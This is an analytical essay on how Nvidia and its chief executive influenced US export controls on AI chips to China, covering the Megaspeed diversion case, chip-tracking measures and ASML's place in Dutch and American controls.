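At its October-quarter rate, Nvidia makes $25 million in operating profit about every 45 minutes, so the size of the pledge doesn't show how much the company wanted the licences. American companies must also report their lobbying spending, but those totals are a poor measure of Huang's influence because a chief executive can talk to a president while spending almost nothing.

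Huang's access may have mattered more because few other people were advising Trump on chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Some denied that the Nvidia and AMD deals were a deliberate change of strategy. They said the administration had gutted the bodies that used to drive export control policy, including the National Security Council, and had left decisions about Chinese technology to the president's whim. If they are right, Huang had to persuade only one person, and few officials were left to argue against him.

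### Did officials already want the sales?

Washington had trade reasons to relax its controls that summer. S&P Global noted that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on chip design software on 2 July, about two weeks before Nvidia announced that it could resume H20 sales. Washington had agreed to lift those restrictions as part of the deal over rare earth magnets. BIS also reportedly held back new controls on China during the tariff talks. *The Washington Times* described both the H20 and the H200 approvals as concessions to Chinese demands.

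Beijing's later reluctance to let in either chip fits this explanation badly. The Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing was pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI processors. Trump may have thought he was giving Beijing something valuable, or Beijing may have hoped that turning down one chip would get it a better one. But Nvidia clearly wanted both approvals, and it is much less clear that the Chinese government did.

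Officials also gave a strategic reason for licensing the H20, which was to keep some Chinese customers for American companies. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that the Trump administration objected to the Biden administration's fixed limit on the performance of chips for China because Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself once it could match that limit. By the same logic, the limit should rise as Chinese chips improve, which Rhodium calls a "sliding scale".

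Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). Nvidia and administration officials told critics in Congress that the reversal on chip sales to China was consistent with US policy, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

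The timing casts some doubt on the idea that officials reached this view without Nvidia's help, though they could have. The administration had blocked the H20 in April, and Huawei's chips can't have improved much by July. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the reversal "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

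The strategic case for the H200 was weaker still. That December, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick that Huawei remained far behind American companies and that its flagship chip seemed to have come from Taiwan and South Korea (*Moolenaar*, 2025). Moolenaar wanted tighter controls, so he had reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But if he was even roughly right, Chinese progress couldn't justify moving from the H20 to the far stronger H200.

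### How to tell persuasion from agreement

A meeting shortly before a decision is weak evidence of influence, because the head of one of the world's most valuable companies would probably have seen Trump even if officials had already made up their minds.

| Evidence | If Nvidia persuaded officials | If officials already agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal papers from before Huang's meetings | Officials planned to keep the ban | Officials were already drafting a reversal |
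| Arguments officials used in private | They took them from Nvidia | They took them from trade negotiators or their own analysts |
| Chips with little trade or strategic value to Washington | Officials approved them when Nvidia asked | Officials refused |
| Periods when Nvidia lost its access | Policy became stricter | Policy stayed much the same |

Most of the internal papers are not public, but Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and will have more power to demand them. Washington licensed comparable AMD chips on the same terms both times, but this doesn't settle the matter. It could reflect a general policy, or AMD could have benefited from Nvidia's campaign.

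Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 was nearly a natural experiment. Four days later, the Commerce Department announced a much stricter rule, which took effect on 19 November. Its limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies apply to data centres anywhere in the world, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) explains that the rule also brought back limits on Chinese shell companies having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung, which Washington had not been fully enforcing.

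Officials can't have written such a rule in four days, so they must have started while Huang still had access. His fall may have affected when they published it. But the scandal that brought him down also made leniency towards China more embarrassing for the administration, which would have encouraged a stricter policy even if Huang had never influenced anyone.

Huang probably helped change the decisions. He is more likely to have influenced the H200 approval than the H20 reversal, because officials had a plausible strategic reason to license the H20 and a much weaker one to license the H200.

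### Where Nvidia lost

Huang's influence has clear limits. He couldn't prevent the H20 ban of April 2025, which was expected to cost Nvidia $5.5 billion and AMD $800 million, according to *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. At the same time, congressional leaders began investigating whether Nvidia had broken earlier export rules. Two months after the H200 approval, Nvidia had sold none of those chips to China, as a Commerce Department official told Congress in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

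Nvidia did better against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers offer their products to US buyers before foreign ones. Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. But Banks avoided a fight with the president over chips. His spokesperson said he "trusts the president's judgment", according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). Congress left the act out of the defence law it passed that December.

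Nvidia's victory was partial, because a month later BIS made protecting American orders a condition of H200 exports. The rule is still better for Nvidia than the bill would have been, since the administration can relax it without asking Congress.

The Chip Security Act, another 2025 bill that Nvidia opposed, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. In November 2026, on the eve of Huang's hearings in Congress, Nvidia said it would take a similar step by making neoclouds use a tool to verify the identity and location of people using its advanced chips (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). It also promised to support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers. By acting first, Nvidia may hope to influence what Congress requires, and it keeps control of the tool in the meantime.

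Congress also reacted to Nvidia's success with Trump. Days after Trump approved the H200, Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the administration to notify Congress before adversaries could buy chips at least as capable as the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared the procedure with the one for arms sales. A year later, McGuire expected Congress to pass the act within weeks. The act would also keep Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, so Huang could no longer get that ban lifted by persuading Trump alone.

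### Which chip companies gain from security policy

Some American chip companies had less reason than Nvidia to oppose Washington's policy towards China. In *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition*, Leung (2023) argues that a company's attitude depends on its place in the supply chain. When the government pays extra for domestic manufacturing, companies that already have factories can collect what Leung calls a "security rent". The CHIPS Act offered them more than $24 billion in tax credits on top of its subsidies. Fabless companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and hire others to make them, lose exports and get little of this money.

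To test the idea, Leung took the 30 most valuable chip companies on US stock markets in March 2023. Eleven were fabless, including Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, and ten both designed and made chips, including Intel and Texas Instruments. Leung analysed their annual and quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. These numbers can be used to measure how differently two companies write about the same subject. Leung then used regressions to see which kinds of company wrote about China and export controls with the most alarm.

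Companies with their own American factories were less pessimistic than fabless ones, especially if they had pledged new investment in the United States. They also tended to depend less on Chinese revenue and to spend more on lobbying. This can't show that lobbying works. Lobbying may have made them less pessimistic by winning them better treatment, but companies with subsidies to gain also have more reason to lobby.

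The sample is only thirty companies, and some of their alarm may reflect legal caution, since securities law requires them to warn investors about risks. The comparison still shows how Washington could split the industry. Restricting exports while subsidising factories gives Intel a reason to accept a policy that hurts Nvidia.

Leung also argues that a serious foreign threat can stop companies from taking over security policy, because officials then have more to lose by giving in to the companies. The H200 approval counts somewhat against this, because officials regarded China as a serious rival and still licensed a chip that many security specialists wanted to withhold.

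### Why large firms rarely block security rules

Large multinational companies have the money and contacts to influence economic policy, yet they have failed to stop many restrictions on trade and investment. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, attributes this partly to securitisation, in which politicians convince people that an economic issue is a matter of national security. Voters pay more attention to such issues, and a company that publicly opposes the rules risks looking disloyal. New kinds of rules also make it hard for a company to predict its losses and decide how much to spend on opposing them. Companies have the least influence when they face both problems.

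Bauerle Danzman developed the theory by tracing the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which widened the US government's power to review foreign investments in American companies, from the first proposals to the detailed regulations. She used documents and lobbying data, and had worked in the bureaucracy that carried out the reviews. The law imposed mixed costs on business, and its supporters successfully presented it as necessary for security. Companies either stayed out of the debate or worked quietly through trade associations, and Congress passed the law with overwhelming support from both parties.

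The investment law is only one case, so it can suggest but not establish the theory that companies resist a rule more when its costs are clear. Nvidia's behaviour is a useful further case. Nvidia knew what the H20 ban would cost, so it could decide much more easily whether to fight. Huang criticised the controls openly, while companies facing the investment law had largely avoided voicing their objections in public. The theory can explain this difference.

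It also explains Nvidia's retreat in November 2026. The scandal made chip sales to China a prominent security issue, and within weeks Nvidia promised to help Congress limit them. The security risks of its chips had changed little since the summer of 2025, but opposing controls in public had become much more damaging to Nvidia.

Bauerle Danzman warns that as more business activities require official permission, companies will have to appease politicians who use that power to extract "political, economic, or personal favors". Nvidia's ballroom pledge could therefore be evidence of either corporate or presidential power. Nvidia may have bought influence over Trump, or Trump may have been able to expect a gift because he controlled Nvidia's licences. Which is more likely depends on whether Nvidia thought it would have got the licences without paying.

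### Can Washington police a company it depends on?

The government also needs Nvidia's products. The Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer, under construction at Argonne National Laboratory, will use 100,000 Nvidia chips. The administration also wants to export complete packages of American AI technology, which for most buyers would start with Nvidia's processors. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* argues that a government that needs Nvidia in these ways is badly placed to police it.

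The argument is weak if it means that Washington fears losing its supply of chips, because Nvidia could hardly refuse to sell to the government that controls its licences. Stricter enforcement against smuggling to China would not leave Argonne short of chips either, and during a shortage it would free some for American customers.

A better version of the argument is that officials who treat Nvidia's foreign sales as a measure of their own success have a reason not to check too closely where the chips go. The government's share of H200 sales adds a financial motive, but a weak one, because the sums are small.

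The strongest evidence for this version is how slowly the Commerce Department acted against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024 but added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and the State and Defense departments had pressed Commerce for months to list it. All four departments serve the same government, with the same AI plans, so dependence on Nvidia can't fully explain the delay. Unlike the others, Commerce must promote American exports as well as control them.

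Another possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm steers its regulator. It doesn't fit the H20 decision very well, because BIS, the regulator, had imposed the ban and Huang took his case to the president. The Megaspeed investigation is a better test, since it involved direct contact between Nvidia and BIS.

In August 2025, the month BIS licensed the H20, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the BIS investigators working on the case. He indicated that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised this, according to a *New York Times* report cited by two Democratic members of Congress. The members asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had received confidential information about the evidence, targets or possible penalties.

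A Commerce Department official told *Newsweek* that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. The official said that when the investigators told Kessler about it, he instructed them to continue handling the case "strictly by the book". Nvidia says that it routinely communicates with BIS to provide information, seek guidance and answer questions.

Teter testified to two House committees in December 2026 that he got in touch after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive. He said that he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information, and that he didn't believe he had encouraged Commerce to list the company or discouraged it from doing so.

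These accounts show that Nvidia approached the investigators but not that it influenced them. A company whose products are at the centre of an investigation has legitimate reasons to call the regulator, and BIS needs the company's records. The case for capture would be strong if investigators had recommended listing Megaspeed before Teter's call and dropped the idea afterwards. If Commerce had already decided to wait, the call probably changed little.

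## Who knows where the chips go, the firm or the state?

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

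At least $21 billion of products billed in Singapore therefore went to other countries. Most of them may have gone to legal data centres, but an export control official couldn't tell from these figures. Nvidia has since begun to count revenue by where its customers are headquartered, which reveals even less about where the chips are.

The panopticon effect worked at SWIFT because SWIFT kept a record of every payment message it carried. Nvidia's records of a chip mostly end with its first sale, often to a manufacturer that builds it into a server. After that, the data centre's owner knows where the server is, and the company that rents out the server knows who is paying to use it.

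Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around export controls, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Smuggling hides where a chip is, an intermediary hides who bought it, and remote access hides who is using it. To stop all three, a government would need records from several companies in several countries.

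### What Nvidia and Washington knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one outside China. American investigators also suspected that some of the chips themselves had gone to China.

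Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Many neoclouds start with little revenue, so the lack of revenue wasn't suspicious in itself, but it should have prompted more questions about a company that went on to acquire billions of dollars' worth of chips.

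The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Teter testified that in late 2024 US authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

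In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Washington therefore suspected Megaspeed well before Nvidia stopped supplying it. Nvidia had the sales records but acted only after investigators asked about Megaspeed.

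Nvidia calls its block on Megaspeed voluntary because Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and BIS hadn't sent an "is informed" letter, which formally tells a company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer. Gioino (2026), in *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*, points out that this helps Huang's defence and makes things worse for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS may have kept quiet at first to avoid alerting Megaspeed, but that reason mostly disappeared once American agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

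BIS took another 17 months to act. On 23 November 2026 it moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS didn't say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there were no public charges or court filings as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

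BIS needed to show only a risk, so it could probably have listed Megaspeed soon after the inspection. The inspectors probably found something suspicious, since a criminal investigation followed.

The delay mattered because Nvidia's block applied only to Nvidia, while an Entity List entry applies to every company that handles goods under US export controls, including the server makers and resellers from which Megaspeed might have bought instead. The Megaspeed entry also covers companies such as Speedmatrix and Swiftdata, whose names a seller might not connect with Megaspeed. Huang told senators in December that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports.

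### Huang's change of position on smuggling

In May 2025, the month Commerce sent its broad request for records, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully.

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He thought the smuggling happened after manufacturers had built the chips into computers for data centres and cloud companies (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to identify the final users because "they're not my customers".

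Weight doesn't stop servers from being smuggled, since a two-tonne machine fits easily into a shipping container with false papers. Criminal cases better support Huang's later account. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, an American server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, with smuggling. One was a co-founder of the company, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). By November prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars in total.

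It is harder to say what Huang knew in May 2025. If Teter is right, US authorities had already asked about Megaspeed, but a request for records isn't evidence of diversion and may not have reached Huang. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Teter also testified that he told Huang "right away" about the June block, while Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later". The conflict is serious for Huang's credibility, but the decision to impose the block came after his May remark.

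Huang testified that he didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that to his knowledge Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so. Nvidia says it complied with export law. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

All of this could be true even if smugglers are sending many chips to China, because a seller's responsibility for what later owners do depends largely on what the seller knew. Under US export rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. But deliberate avoidance is hard to prove, so a company that asks its customers few questions may be safer than one that asks, gets a worrying answer and sells anyway.

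Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Lutnick in March 2026 to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's licences for China. Nvidia responded that diversion is "a losing proposition" for buyers because it doesn't service or support diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. Huang can hardly have misled everyone at Commerce, which had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. He may have had more influence on officials outside the department, or on Trump, if they didn't know about the investigation.

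### Who would gain from better checks

Companies and officials have proposed or adopted several ways to learn more about where chips are and who uses them, and these methods differ in who gets the information.

| Check | What it reveals | Who sees it first | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is where it should be | The chip's owner and probably Nvidia | Who is using the chip; chips that go offline |
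| Identity checks on people who rent chips | Who the customer is | The company that rents out the chips | Customers behind shell companies |
| Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Which data centres rent to China on a large scale | BIS | Small or undeclared rentals |

#### Location checks

On 30 November 2026, a week after BIS moved against Megaspeed, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, and Nvidia says they can use the results in BIS audits. It relies on data from the servers and delays in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

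Delays help show where a chip is because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. That range includes data centres in southern Malaysia but excludes China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network also causes delays.

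The chip's identity has to be verified too, or another chip nearby could respond in its place. Fleet Intelligence can use cryptography to verify that a chip is genuine, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool is free, and anyone can inspect its code.

The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, while Amazon alone agreed in August to install another 2 million. Nvidia's new requirement doesn't apply to American companies or to foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds. Huang admitted that some customers and countries may refuse the tool, and Beijing already suspects American chips of having back doors. If a smuggler kept a chip off the internet, Nvidia would know that it had stopped reporting but not where it had gone.

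Location checks would still give Nvidia more information about its customers than it has now, and perhaps more power over them. During a shortage, Nvidia could delay a neocloud's next delivery until the neocloud accounted for its missing chips. BIS would get the information only through audits, unless Congress required companies to report it directly.

Nvidia's tool could also become a practical condition for getting a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use the tool if that helped customers win approval. If BIS came to expect Fleet Intelligence in applications, competitors such as AMD would need an equivalent.

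#### The rule on rented chips

The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has been in force since 19 November. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, called it a proposed rule, but BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses in its other chip rules. That is roughly 760 H200s. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies if an owner buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies.

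To apply the rule, sellers have to ask data centres about their tenants, and data centres have to find out who owns those tenants. This is hardest for small cloud companies, which have fewer lawyers and know less about corporate ownership than Amazon or Microsoft. Rudometkin complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements.

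Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to declare its Chinese customers. Washington is using its ability to cut companies off to make them hand over information, which combines the chokepoint and panopticon effects that Farrell and Newman describe as separate powers.

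That threat has less force against an operator that already has all the chips it needs. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres that had no other Chinese customers, which would give it 7,000 chips without any site reaching the threshold. The chips would be too scattered to be much use for training a large model, but they could run finished models well.

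The same rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. This requirement is simpler and probably more useful for tracking chips, because sellers need a licence whether or not they know how the chips will be used. Exporters must also report what they ship to the American-owned buyers that the rule exempts, so BIS will have a record of most legal shipments to the region where Megaspeed operated. It won't learn about later resales unless the companies involved apply for a licence or an investigator discovers them.

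#### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia also promised on 30 November to apply the rental rule worldwide, keep inspecting chips at customers' sites and support legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It created the post of chief compliance officer and appointed a vice president to lead a national security team. The compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, which had already set up a committee to oversee export controls.

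For years, Nvidia didn't need to know where its chips ended up, so these promises are a real change, and pressure from Washington was the main cause. But Nvidia chose which customers must use its tool, and when its new compliance staff find a suspicious customer, Nvidia will usually know before Washington does.

### What a licence is worth when the firm has the records

BIS already depended on Nvidia for information before the chips left the factory. Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, testified that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced American AI chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal to Washington (Evans 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*).

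The Chinese buyers were helping to write conditions meant to restrain them, although regulators often ask companies for technical advice and BIS could reject anything it disliked. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, criticised Nvidia for helping companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions. Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had ended up. If BIS made none either, it had to take the buyers' word that they were complying.

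Licence conditions deter cheating only if cheaters are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a reseller would make $10,000 by diverting a chip undetected but lose $40,000 in fines and future business if caught (both figures are invented). Diversion would be profitable as long as the chance of getting caught was below one in five. If Washington raised fines enough to double the loss to $80,000, a chance of one in nine would be enough to deter the reseller. Washington can raise penalties by itself, but the chance of catching someone depends on records and tools that mostly belong to companies.

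BIS has the most power before a sale, when an applicant has to answer its questions to get the chips. It loses much of that power once the chips have shipped, although a buyer that expects to need more still has a reason to cooperate. The current shortage strengthens that reason, because few data centre operators can risk losing their place in the queue. If chips became plentiful and Chinese ones improved, fewer operators would worry about losing access to Nvidia's products, and BIS would probably learn less from them.

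More information would help BIS only if its officials were willing to act on it. By the summer of 2025 they had asked for Nvidia's sales records, inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. Megaspeed could still legally buy chips from other companies in much of Southeast Asia for more than a year afterwards.

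## Does ASML give power to the company, the Netherlands or the United States?

ASML can keep track of its products far more easily than Nvidia can, because its engineers work alongside its machines in customers' factories. But ASML is a Dutch company, so the Netherlands licenses its exports. This creates a difficulty for Washington, because the Dutch and American governments don't always agree about China.

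ASML is a good test of whether a chokepoint gives a smaller country leverage, because the best-known alternative to its EUV machines, nanoimprint lithography, presses patterns onto a wafer with a stamp that wears out too quickly. Rishi Sunak, Britain's former prime minister, has suggested that other countries follow an "ASML strategy" of occupying chokepoints. But Dylan argues in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that even ASML gives the Netherlands little leverage. If that is right, most countries that copy the strategy will probably be disappointed.

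### How ASML came to depend on American technology

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between the electronics company Philips and ASM International, with help from the Dutch economics ministry. Government subsidies paid for about half of its early research. But EUV came largely from the United States. When Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML formed its own consortium with Zeiss, a German optics company, in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later.

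Intel supported the merger because it wanted more potential suppliers. Tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, ASML's main competitors. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. ASML was then the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

ASML still relies on American factories. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in California makes tools that find defects in the finished pattern. The light source uses lasers from Trumpf, a German company, to heat droplets of molten tin until they emit EUV light. Because glass absorbs this light, the machine directs it with mirrors that only Zeiss can make.

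ASML owns Cymer, but Cymer's factory in San Diego is still subject to American law. Washington could stop ASML's EUV production by blocking exports of the light sources made there. That would badly hurt American companies, because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make chips for Nvidia and Apple. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a more practical threat, because it can be used to block particular sales to China without disrupting the rest of ASML's business.

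### The negotiations over DUV machines

Export controls had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers partly made up for this with older DUV machines and American tools that deposit and etch material on a wafer. In October 2022 the United States restricted 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt similar controls. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the following month that Washington couldn't simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too".

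President Biden raised the subject with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of immersion DUV machines. Japan was also part of the deal. Broeders and colleagues describe the deal as an informal understanding that bound nobody until each government wrote its own rules.

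The rules that followed depend on dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how far a machine may misalign a new chip layer with the one beneath it. A smaller number means a more precise machine.

| Date | Government | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, ASML's most advanced DUV models |
| October 2023 | United States | Required licences for machines between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres if they were going to make advanced chips |
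| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required its own licences for machines between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres |
| December 2024 | United States | Applied the foreign direct product rule to more equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the added restrictions |

In October 2023 the United States lowered the de minimis threshold to zero for machines built in the Netherlands, claiming authority over any that contained even one American part.

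The Dutch took 11 months to match this American rule, which then no longer applied to those exports. The Dutch government recovered its authority over ASML's sales by adopting the restriction that the United States wanted.

The American rule may also have suited the Dutch, because while it was in force they could tell China that the United States had left them no choice. They had reason to worry about China's reaction, as its retaliation over the Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia showed in 2025.

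### What ASML gained from the delay

ASML's sales to China rose sharply as the restrictions took effect. In September 2023 the Dutch government licensed ASML to keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's own lithography makers would need more than seven years to build that many at their 2026 rate.

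| China's share of ASML's sales | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 14% | 29% |
| Immersion DUV machines | 26% | 45% |

In 2024 China's share of immersion DUV sales reached 70%. By then the Dutch had restricted ASML's best DUV machines, but Chinese factories could still buy many of the others.

American officials thought the shipments broke the January deal. One of them told Dylan that the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. He blamed the Dutch government, according to another American official. The Dutch government was surprised by how much ASML had sold, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. In January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the most advanced models.

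The Dutch and US governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. ASML gained from the extra sales, which it made under Dutch licences before Washington had noticed how many machines were leaving.

### Did the Netherlands have leverage over Washington?

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who took part in the negotiations. The interviews supported the view that without American pressure, the Netherlands wouldn't have restricted DUV exports when it did. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

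The officials also said Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start, and one called the rule a "pistol on the table". They gave two main reasons for holding back. Some worried that allies would design American parts out of their products, and that Washington would lose its leverage over them in the long run. The more important reason was the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies instead of coercing them. None of the former American officials said they had delayed because the Dutch might retaliate.

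That is strong evidence against the idea that Washington feared losing access to ASML's machines, but weaker evidence that the Dutch had no influence at all. Washington was asking for limits on sales to China, which was never likely to make the Dutch cut off American chipmakers, so officials had little reason to think about retaliation. They were also looking back after ASML's sales to China had soared, and several regretted not acting faster, so they may remember their caution as generosity.

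The study is a preview of a longer paper, based on a few weeks of research, and Dylan doesn't say how many people took part. If only three American officials did, their silence about retaliation means much less than if twenty did.

Dylan may also be too quick to reject the idea that the October 2022 controls were a concession. They cost American companies sales, and Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called them a "down payment" meant to show allies that the United States had "skin in the game". Dylan argues that Washington wouldn't have imposed them unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. That is probably true, but Washington might still have preferred its allies to move first, or at the same time. Its need for Dutch cooperation may have led it to act first without changing its policy.

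### Did ASML have more leverage than its government?

Broeders and colleagues studied the same negotiations and concluded that ASML had a high degree of corporate autonomy, meaning that it could follow its own course when governments pressed it to serve their aims. ASML had signalled that it would follow the letter of the agreement and restrict only its most advanced machines. Dutch officials advised the Americans to contact ASML directly if they wanted to limit sales before January 2024, which implies that the Dutch government did not fully control the company.

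The best evidence of ASML's own power comes from its dealings with the Dutch government. In 2024 the Netherlands committed €2.5 billion to infrastructure and education around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, partly to keep the company from moving major operations abroad. ASML wanted housing for its employees and access to foreign workers, and it had leverage because it could expand in another country. But it would need American technology wherever it built its next factory, so being able to move doesn't give it the same leverage over the United States.

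Other parts of the case are less convincing. In 2019 ASML bought Mapper, a struggling Dutch lithography company whose technology it didn't need, because the Dutch and American governments didn't want a Chinese buyer to get it. Broeders and colleagues count this as autonomy, since ASML had the money and expertise to make the purchase. But it looks at least as much like a favour to the two governments.

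The example points to a problem with their definition. Under it, an autonomous company can comply with governments as well as defy them, so almost anything ASML does could count as autonomy. A stricter test would be whether ASML did something a government had tried to prevent. By that test, the shipments of late 2023 showed autonomy, but only for a few months.

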